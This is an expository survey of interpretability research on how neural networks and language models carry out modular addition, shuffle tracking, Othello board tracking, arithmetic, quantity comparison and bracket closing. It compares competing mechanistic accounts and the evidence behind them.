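Imagine the numbers from 0 to P − 1 spread evenly round a circle, with the number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/P, and the *frequency* k is how many times the sequence goes round the circle. A network can store a as the coordinates of its point, (cos wa, sin wa). Two identities from school trigonometry then give the point for a + b:

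cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

So the network only has to multiply and add coordinates. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°, the angle for 1. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 13 and 1 are the same point on the clock.

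To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc.

The values cos wc and sin wc don't depend on the question, so they can be fixed weights. The right answer scores 1 and every other candidate scores less.

With P = 113 and a single circle of frequency 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, so a little noise would cause mistakes. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up the scores. An answer that is off by one scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97 on these circles. If they all count equally, it loses by about −2 to 5. (Pretrained language models also place numbers on circles.)

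Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing that the network's weights and internal values rose and fell periodically as a or b increased. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores had only ten significant directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. The identities accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along these directions.

The most convincing evidence comes from replacing the network's scores with the formula, which reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. If the formula had missed an important part of the method, the replacement should have raised the loss, so the differences between the network and the formula seem to be mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

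The method is general for sums modulo 113, but the network can't do sums modulo 59 because its input and output weights place exactly 113 numbers on each circle. The attention and neurons between those weights might be less specific to 113. To test this, researchers could leave them unchanged and give the network new input and output weights for 59 or 200 numbers. Because 113 is prime, each circle already has 113 different points, so the new points would fall between the ones used in training. If the sums came out right, the attention and neurons would contain a rule for adding angles and not just a set of answers for 113 positions.

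### How calculation replaced memorisation

The network soon got all its training questions right but failed on most questions it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on those rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

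Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training questions. This should ruin the circle method but do little harm to memorised answers, which don't depend on any particular frequencies. In a second test, they kept only the five frequencies.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its loss hardly changed on either training or new questions, but removing the five frequencies did more and more harm. The network was gradually moving to the circle method on questions it already answered correctly. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, it got rid of the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new questions jumped only then.

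The likely cause is weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The circle method needs less total weight than a stored list of answers, so training eventually favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not grok this task. Barez and colleagues note that this account, in which two circuits compete, also predicted effects that researchers then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked stops generalising when training continues on a much smaller dataset.

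For about 8,000 passes, the network had a perfect training score while its method changed. During this time it was partly memorising the sums and partly calculating them, so there was no yes-or-no answer to which it had learned to do. Researchers could measure the change only once they knew the finished method. Nanda and colleagues say they can't yet predict when such a jump will happen.

### Clock and Pizza

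The circle method requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with P = 59 and fixed the attention in some of them so that it could only average the two inputs. The networks with fixed attention also learned to answer every question correctly.

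The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line at half the required angle. Half-angles are ambiguous on a clock. The sums 3 and 15 are the same hour, but half of 90° is 45° and half of 450° is 225°, which is the opposite direction. The network therefore has to double the angle, and it can do that with absolute values, because

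|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17, and pairs of ordinary neurons can compute absolute values. The final score for each answer c is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues call this method "Pizza", because it divides the inside of the circle into slices, and the method with multiplication "Clock". The Pizza score has a factor that depends on a − b, which the Clock score lacks, and this factor makes Pizza weak on numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell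 to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles still got everything right.

Two measurements distinguished the networks. The first compares how the scores respond to small changes in the stored coordinates of a and of b. The responses should be the same if the network averages the coordinates, but generally not if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. The second measurement is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that is unrelated to a − b. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

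Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. As the share increased, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. All of them had perfect accuracy, so testing their answers could not have revealed the change. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy represented numbers on a circle, and the share was about 10% or less in most deeper ones. The others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how those networks work for later research.

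Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that even in the Pizza networks, earlier researchers confirmed the doubling step by listing the neurons' output for every possible input. With so few inputs, this checks completely what the neurons do, but it doesn't show how they do it.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025 argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of the same thing. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both with the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. Each remainder leaves a short list of candidates, and 10 is the only number on both lists. In the networks, each circle gives high scores to the candidates near the right answer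 on that circle, and the candidate that scores high on every circle gets the highest total.

A few circles are provably enough if the frequencies are random. The formula from the proof implies that with P = 113, six circles give at least a 95% chance that the right answer's score will exceed every other score by more than a tenth of the maximum. With P = 1,000,000, fourteen circles are enough for the same guarantee. In Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of P, as the theory predicts.

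This makes Clock and Pizza one algorithm in the sense that two maze-searching programs can be the same algorithm even if they store unexplored paths differently. They still differ in that Clock multiplies and Pizza averages. As Seiller's definition implies, whether they are one algorithm or two depends on what counts as a step.

In the other paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock method hardly ever occurs in trained networks. They found that the input to each first-layer neuron is close to a sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase for each neuron, these sums form the disc of midpoints that defines Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect from those with fixed attention.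 The researchers also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own Clock network and found the Pizza disc in it.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in the same way, but it probably doesn't settle what they do next. A network that used only the sum of the two stored points would respond equally to a small change in either, and the Clock network didn't. If the neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network had produced exactly the Pizza quantity, the Clock formula would have accounted for 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation. The measured figure was 93 to 98%, so the network's scores must have depended less on a − b than pure Pizza scores do.

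### Four candidates for tracking shuffles

In these studies, the researchers mostly found a pattern first and then worked out which method would produce it. Li, Guo and Andreas worked in the other direction. Their task was to track a row of three or five objects through a series of shuffles, like the cups in the earlier examples. Before examining any network, they listed four methods it might use and worked out what patching and probing should show for each:

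- *Sequential:* each layer applies one more shuffle.
- *Parallel:* a fixed number of layers finds the result for any length, which is possible for three objects but, on the usual assumption about complexity classes, not for five.
- *Associative:* each layer combines neighbouring blocks of shuffles in pairs.
- *Parity-associative:* early layers work out whether the arrangement is an odd or even number of swaps from the start, and later layers find the rest by pairwise combination.

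The patching test uses two sequences that differ only in the first shuffle. It runs the network on the altered sequence but, at one layer, restores the values from the original sequence at every position from the start up to some point. Whether the original answer comes back shows how far information about the first shuffle has travelled by that layer.

Take a sequence of eight shuffles. In the sequential method, the first shuffle's effect moves along by one position per layer. In the associative method, the block that contains it doubles in length with each layer, so the researcher has to restore twice as many positions each time:

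| Method | Positions to restore before layer 1 and after layers 1, 2 and 3 | Final arrangements a probe can read | Parity a probe can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | a few more with each layer | rises with the arrangements, or stays flat |
| Parallel, if it takes two layers | 1, 1, 8, 8 | all, after a fixed number of layers | all, after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | twice as many with each layer | rises with the arrangements, or stays flat |
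| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 if both sequences end with the same parity; otherwise all 8 once the network has the parity | twice as many with each layer | all, after a fixed number of layers |

Language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families were trained on sequences of 100 shuffles to predict the correct arrangement after every shuffle. Some models matched the associative predictions, others matched the parity-associative predictions, and none matched the sequential or parallel predictions. Patching and probing always gave the same classification for a model.

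The failure to find the sequential method is not very informative, because a 12-layer model that applied one shuffle per layer could not handle 100 shuffles. The absence of the parallel method with three objects is more interesting, because it suggests that training tends to produce pairwise combination even where a shallower exact method exists.

Other evidence supports the division into two types. Parity-associative models had attention heads that attended mainly to shuffles with an odd number of swaps, which a network needs to count to track parity. In the three-object parity-associative model, the strongest of these heads favoured odd shuffles at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the corresponding associative model did so at more than about 3%. After roughly the second layer, a probe on the parity-associative model gave the right arrangement a probability of one third.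 This would be expected if the model represented only the parity, because three of the six possible arrangements have each parity.

### What decides which method a model learns

Sometimes the order of the training examples determined which type a model became. Model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types, whether or not they were pretrained on ordinary text. Pythia models usually became associative if they were pretrained and parity-associative if they started from random weights.

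Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which method a model learned by training it on a preliminary task. Models that first learned to predict only the parity became parity-associative, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents, where some shuffles tended to occur together, all became associative. Learning to predict random items first had no effect. So the same architecture can learn either method, and a model's final task does not determine which one it uses.

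Associative models generally coped better with long sequences than parity-associative models. For each model, the researchers recorded the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%, both for the whole arrangement and for its parity alone. The two lengths were the same in associative models, but in parity-associative models accuracy on the whole arrangement fell at a shorter length than accuracy on parity.

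This difference also appeared when five GPT-2 models were trained on gradually longer sequences. All five were perfect on the first 25 shuffles. The two that became associative could continue from 25 to 50 shuffles, but the three that became parity-associative could not. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the part of the calculation left over after parity is brittle and may rely on heuristics or memorisation. The representation of this remainder also varied between runs.

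Both types failed beyond some length, usually close to that of the training sequences. Twelve layers of ideal pairwise combination are enough for 4,096 shuffles, so a shortage of layers can't be the reason. The models may have failed to handle unfamiliar positions, or their layers may have learned to combine only the blocks that occur in sequences of about 100 shuffles.

Li, Guo and Andreas state that their predicted patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each method, so a model that shows a pattern could be using a different method that moves information the same way. For example, a model with a separate stored table in every layer would also match the associative pattern. The results are good evidence about which positions exchange information and when, but weaker evidence that the layers apply one general rule for combining shuffles.

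Testing a list of candidate methods is still better than looking for signs of a single favourite, because a result can count against a candidate as well as for it. Its main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Li, Guo and Andreas knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative method, and without it on the list, half of their GPT-2 models would have been hard to explain.

### A board inside OthelloGPT

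Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on move lists from 20 million random games. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the move OthelloGPT ranked as most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

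The Othello network had not simply memorised games. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate on games with all four openings was only 0.02%. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal values. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes trained on an untrained network. When the researchers changed the internal values so that the probe read a different disc on one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

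Later work found that OthelloGPT represents the board in a simpler way, as Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a probe that only takes weighted sums of the network's activations can recover this with more than 99% accuracy. Many people concluded that OthelloGPT had learned a model of the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) still describes it as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board.

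But a network can represent the board accurately without having a general rule for updating it. In the forum post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for the calculation that produces this representation and found many small rules. For example, one neuron in an early layer activates when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network towards recording B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron does not apply the same rule anywhere else on the board. It also activates by mistake when the disc on B4 or C4 belongs to the wrong player, and later layers have to correct the result.

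Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in the part of the network that chooses legal moves. Individual neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detected 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Their best guess was that OthelloGPT uses a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues, including two people from the earlier project, later automated the search by trying to predict each neuron's activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked reasonably well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. To test whether these neurons mattered, they disabled the ones for a particular pattern. For moves outside the middle of the board, this cut the move's probability by more than 90% in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared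 with 8% where a different pattern did. So the local rules do affect the network's choices, but in most positions something else kept the probability from falling that far.

### Whether a complete set of local rules is a heuristic

A rule that covers one corner of the board looks like a heuristic on its own. A commenter on the 2024 post objects that any fast parallel method looks like this when its parts are examined separately. A circuit that adds two numbers in a few steps also consists of simple local checks, and an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs such checks when it runs. The commenter suggests that a collection of local rules counts as an algorithm if a short program could generate all of them.

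The 1,036 patterns pass this test. Each one is a line from an empty square through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. The board has exactly 1,036 such lines, 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. A network that checked all of them correctly would find every legal move on an 8 × 8 board, so its rules would be a computational shortcut that does all the checks at once, rather than a bounded heuristic for that game.

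A stored table can also pass the test, because a short program can generate its entries even if the network contains no such program. For example, a short program can generate all 12,769 answers to sums modulo 113, but a network that had memorised those answers would not have learned to add. OthelloGPT could likewise have stored a separate detector for each of the 1,036 patterns on an 8 × 8 board. Those detectors would not cover the rest of the 2,256 patterns on a 10 × 10 board.

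According to another comment, the architecture may force the network to use many local detectors. The obvious way to work out the board is to update it after every move, but that can take 60 steps and OthelloGPT has only eight layers. It also can't look up the board it computed at the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, too late for the earlier layers that need it. Even a rule that worked anywhere on the board would have to run separately at every location within the same forward pass. So we can't infer much from the many local detectors about whether the network learned them from one general principle.

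One half of the network detects patterns that make a move legal, which is an exact check. The other half uses heuristics such as the rule about A4, and other rules must outweigh that rule when it is wrong. The description "bag of heuristics" fits this half well. If so, OthelloGPT's rare errors should be concentrated in positions where many of these rules give the wrong result at once. Random games may hardly ever produce such positions, but researchers who know the rules could construct them.

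To find out whether the local rules have a common source, researchers could train a new network on games in which one particular pattern, such as a diagonal line ending at G1, never makes a move legal. Training would still include the same pattern elsewhere on the board and moves to G1 that are legal for other reasons. Evans's speaker faces a similar test, hearing 19 sentences and having to understand the other 81. If the network then accepted the missing pattern at G1, it would have learned something more general than a list of places where the pattern makes a move legal. The experiment without C5 openings does not test this, because nearly all the same local patterns appear later in the remaining games.

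## How pretrained language models add numbers and close brackets

Unlike OthelloGPT and the modular addition networks, which each learned a single task, a pretrained language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind, so the parts that add numbers also do other work. Two studies of largely the same models reached opposite main conclusions about how they add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concluded that they use the Clock method, which adds positions on circles.

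Both groups used the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. But most of their detailed evidence comes from different models:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model studied most closely | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Its accuracy on addition | 97% | 80.5% |
| Numbers in the problems | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Main object of description | single neurons | all the values at one token's position |

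GPT-J got only 23% of additions right in the first study, which used larger numbers and a prompt without instructions. So the two groups were not studying quite the same ability, even in the models they both tested.

### Subtracting 68 from 226 with a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues began with activation patching between pairs of prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network then wrote the answer there. A probe could read the answer at that position only from about layer 16 of 32.

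Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answers. Each neuron activates on certain inputs and raises the scores of certain answers. One neuron in layer 24 activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number or particular digits.

Together, such neurons could produce 158. Suppose the range neuron raises the scores of all 31 answers from 150 to 180 equally. If a second neuron raises the scores of answers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get a boost from both. A third neuron that does the same for answers with a 5 in the tens place then puts 158 ahead. None of the three picks out 158 alone, and a few other neurons could raise the scores of wrong answers, as long as 158 still has the highest total.

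The researchers sorted neurons by the pattern they respond to, such as a range, a remainder after division by a small number, particular digits or two equal numbers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. A neuron counts as a match if 60% of its strongest responses fit the pattern, so the match can be loose.

They then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 66% on prompts that fitted the type's pattern, and the effect on other prompts was generally smaller. The model still got most of the matching prompts right, partly because several types of neuron support each answer. Disabling neurons from all the types that applied to a prompt did far more damage than disabling the same number of other neurons.

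The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, but this figure doesn't mean that the circuit answered 96% of the questions correctly. Let n be the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer, so that n = 1 when the model is right. Faithfulness is

(n_circuit − n_none) / (1 − n_none),

where n_circuit is the value when everything outside the circuit stays at its average output, and n_none is the value when everything does. Suppose n_none is 0.5 and the circuit gives the right answer 98% of the winning score. Faithfulness is then 0.96, although the circuit's answer is wrong. The researchers also measured it only on prompts that the whole model answered correctly.

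Llama3-8B's mistakes do not seem to come from a shortage of matching neurons. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The heuristic neurons accumulated gradually, and disabling 25 of the relevant ones per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The modular addition network, by contrast, memorised answers before it learned to calculate them.

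### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with the values that a model stores for a single number. In GPT-J, nine quantities describe much of what the model uses about a number a when it adds:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first quantity arranges numbers along a line, and each cosine and sine pair arranges them on a circle. The line and each circle together form a helix that completes one turn every T numbers.

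To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, start with their angles, which are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a noisy reading gives a rough answer, and the circles with shorter periods make it exact. All four circles repeat after 100, so 34 and 134 have the same position on each, and the line, or something else in the model, has to distinguish them.

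A straight line alone would be too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number representations and tried adding along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum and replaced its values for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number. This raised the score of the answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own values for the different number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

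In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock method, but the MLPs could also use the Pizza method. Because the evidence covers only what the model represents before and after this step, "Clock" is a looser label here than it was for the small networks.

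The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its neurons, unlike GPT-J's, can multiply two weighted sums.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had earlier found similar periodic features and tested what they do. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right. They then removed either the slow waves (periods longer than about 10) or the fast waves from the outputs of its components:

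| Part of the network | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, the answers were off by less than 6. So the slow waves supply the approximate size of the answer, and the fast waves help supply its last digit.

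The network learns the periodic features from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network from random weights on sums alone, it developed none, reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 Small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% when it started with a pretrained model's number representations. All the test sums came from the same range as the training sums, so these scores don't show whether the method works for larger numbers.

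### Whether the accounts conflict

A neuron that becomes active for sums ending in 8 is a heuristic in one description and a reading of a circle in the other. Let s be the sum. A neuron can weight the two coordinates on the circle with period 10 so that its total input is

cos(2π(s − 8)/10).

This is 1 when s ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower for every other digit. With a threshold of 0.9, the neuron responds only to sums ending in 8. Similarly, a neuron for even sums can use the circle with period 2, and a neuron for a range of results can use the line. Many of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found may therefore be computed from a helix.

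Some neurons are harder to explain with the helix. One subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B responds to results divisible by 8, but none of the helix's four circles gives a remainder after division by 8. The neuron might combine several readings of the helix, or the model might also represent numbers in a way that the helix leaves out. Llama3-8B is closely related to the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the weakest evidence of a Clock.

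Both accounts are also missing the same step. Saying that a neuron responds to results ending in 8 doesn't explain how the model found the last digit of the result. A neuron of the simple kind, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can't work it out from separate information about the two numbers. If it responds to 9 − 1 and 8 − 0, its total input for those two problems is above twice the threshold. The problems 9 − 0 and 8 − 1 contain the same digits and produce the same total, so the neuron must respond to at least one of them as well, although neither result ends in 8. Something earlier in the network must therefore have combined the numbers already. (Llama's multiplying neurons may be able to do part of this work themselves.)

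This affects most of the heuristics that researchers have labelled. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applied the same labels to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition in several formats. For sums written in symbols, 1,813 of the 2,304 labels described the result and the other 491 described the numbers being added.

The accounts differ on whether the neurons all read one stored sum or each compute a separate fact from the two numbers. If they read a stored sum, changing it should change their responses together. Otherwise, many of them should be unaffected. For GPT-J, the evidence favours a stored sum, because inserting a nine-term helix for a + b at the last position had much of the same effect as inserting the model's own values. Running this test on Llama3-8B and measuring each neuron's response would be more informative than finding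 more heuristics.

The models' mistakes fit both accounts. When GPT-J gave a wrong number in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, it was exactly ten too high or too low 74% of the time. The four circles could produce this mistake, because if they count equally, an answer that is off by ten scores 3.81, close to the right answer's 4, while one that is off by one scores only 1.12. Neurons that respond to last digits would produce the same mistake. Missing carries would too, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, so missing carries don't explain GPT-J's errors. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's wrong answers were always off by a multiple of ten, but carrying mistakes could explain those errors.

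The two accounts predict somewhat different failures outside the tested range. A neuron for results from 240 to 270 doesn't help when the result is 1,250, so a bag of heuristics should fail in the ranges for which training has produced too few neurons. Adding angles works for any two numbers on the circles, so a model that did this should keep getting last digits right while its estimate of the sum's size gradually becomes less accurate. However, the main direction in GPT-J's number representations changes abruptly at 100, so three-digit numbers may not be on the same helix.

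Both studies used only numbers that the model receives as a single token, which for Llama means numbers below about 1,000. But Llama models can add longer numbers too. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly added numbers of one to six digits 97% of the time. In 482,913 + 117,087, the first three digits of the answer are 600 instead of 599 because the last three digits produce a carry. If the model receives each number in two pieces, it needs this carry before it can write the first piece of the answer. Neither a helix nor a bag of heuristics for single tokens explains how the model computes the carry.

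### Carries, word problems and calendars

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to find that the last digit is 5. This division of labour is like the one between slow and fast waves. The estimate only has to be within five of the true answer, because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's explanation of its arithmetic can therefore come from text about arithmetic, so it is poor evidence that the model used any particular method.

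Yan trained probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and could detect carries in the ones, tens and hundreds places from about layer 14. By layer 19, the probes detected all three almost perfectly and could also decode the sum. The correct answer became the model's top prediction only between layers 23 and 31.

Yan sees this as a sign that the model works step by step, though not necessarily by the method people use. In written addition, the carry from the ones column has to be worked out first because it can change the carry from the tens column. The probes did not clearly show this order, since all three carries became fully readable at about the same layer. A probe might also compute a carry that the model never uses. In 36 + 59 = 95, for example, a probe could detect the carry from the tens digits alone, because 3 and 5 make 8 but the sum has a 9.

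Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons for a problem written as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. The three sets of neurons overlapped most when the researchers kept only the 50 to 100 strongest per layer. For problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, they then copied the values of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

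They conclude that most of these failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits for each format. But the copied neurons are in the half of the network that writes the answer, and many of them respond to features of the result, so the transfer may have supplied a finished answer. It shows that the model could still turn the copied values into the right output in the other format, but not that it could have calculated those values in that format. The shared neurons also didn't behave identically across formats. For addition, 54% of them received exactly the same labels in all three formats, and the average across operations was 31%.

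Questions about the calendar can require addition without mentioning it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about months and weekdays. Seven months after August, for instance, would be month 15, which the model then has to convert to March. The researchers found directions in the model's internal values that encode sums in ordinary addition problems, then changed the values along those directions while the model worked on a question about months. This moved the answer towards most of the target months for "Seven months after January", but largely failed for "Three months after January".

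A network trained only on months could use a circle with twelve positions, like the circles with 113 positions in the modular addition network. Llama doesn't seem to learn one even with more training. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training on questions about months sharpened a model's existing circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

This reuse is good evidence that the model's addition isn't a list of answers to arithmetic prompts. Disabling the addition directions would test this further. If the model then lost the ability to do all three tasks (sums, months and weekdays), the loss would fit the pattern that Evans and Davies took as a sign of a common cause. But the method could be shared without being general. The questions in the months task go at most 24 months ahead, so the sums never exceed 36.

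### Choosing between 110 cm and 1.2 m

The case for a heuristic is clearer when models compare measurements. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions like "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If the numbers are r₁ and r₂ and the sizes of the units are s₁ and s₂, the answer depends on whether

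(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

is positive or negative. In this example the numbers contribute about 1.96 and the units contribute −2, so the total is −0.04 and the second length is slightly larger.

The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero. A general procedure with a little noise would show the same decline, so Sasaki and colleagues also tried to predict how strongly a model preferred one quantity to the other. When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths that were close, the exact total explained only 2% of the variation in its preference. Two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. If the model were making the exact comparison with some noise, those facts should matter little when the numbers and units nearly cancel out.

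They also changed the model's internal values, and could steer its answers more effectively by altering the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than by altering each quantity's size on a common scale. This suggests that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units. On its own, the result doesn't point to a heuristic, because the formula above adds exactly those two differences and is always right. The close comparisons provide the evidence that the model's method is crude.

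This account also predicts that the questions the model gets wrong will be those where the larger number has the smaller unit and the two quantities are nearly equal. Anyone can write such questions without looking inside the model again.

### A reliable head in a model that answers wrongly

A model can contain a component that nearly always favours the right answer and still give the wrong one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to CodeLlama-7b, that they tested on closing brackets in code. They gave the models unfinished lines like "print(str(str(617", which needs three closing brackets. The models have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so each model had to choose the right one in a single forward pass. All seven always succeeded when the line needed one or two brackets, but the GPT-2 models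 always failed when it needed four.

Each attention head and neuron contributes separately to the scores of the four tokens, so the researchers could check which token each one favoured. They called a mechanism "sound" if the component at its end was at least 70% accurate for more than one number of brackets, and "faulty" otherwise. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were that accurate for only one number of brackets, six for two, and one for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%.

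A single neuron can't be that versatile, because it always adds the same set of scores, which its activity can only scale up, scale down or reverse. It can favour one token when its activity is positive and another when it is negative, but not four different tokens in turn. For example, one CodeLlama neuron that raises the score for four brackets also raises the score for three.

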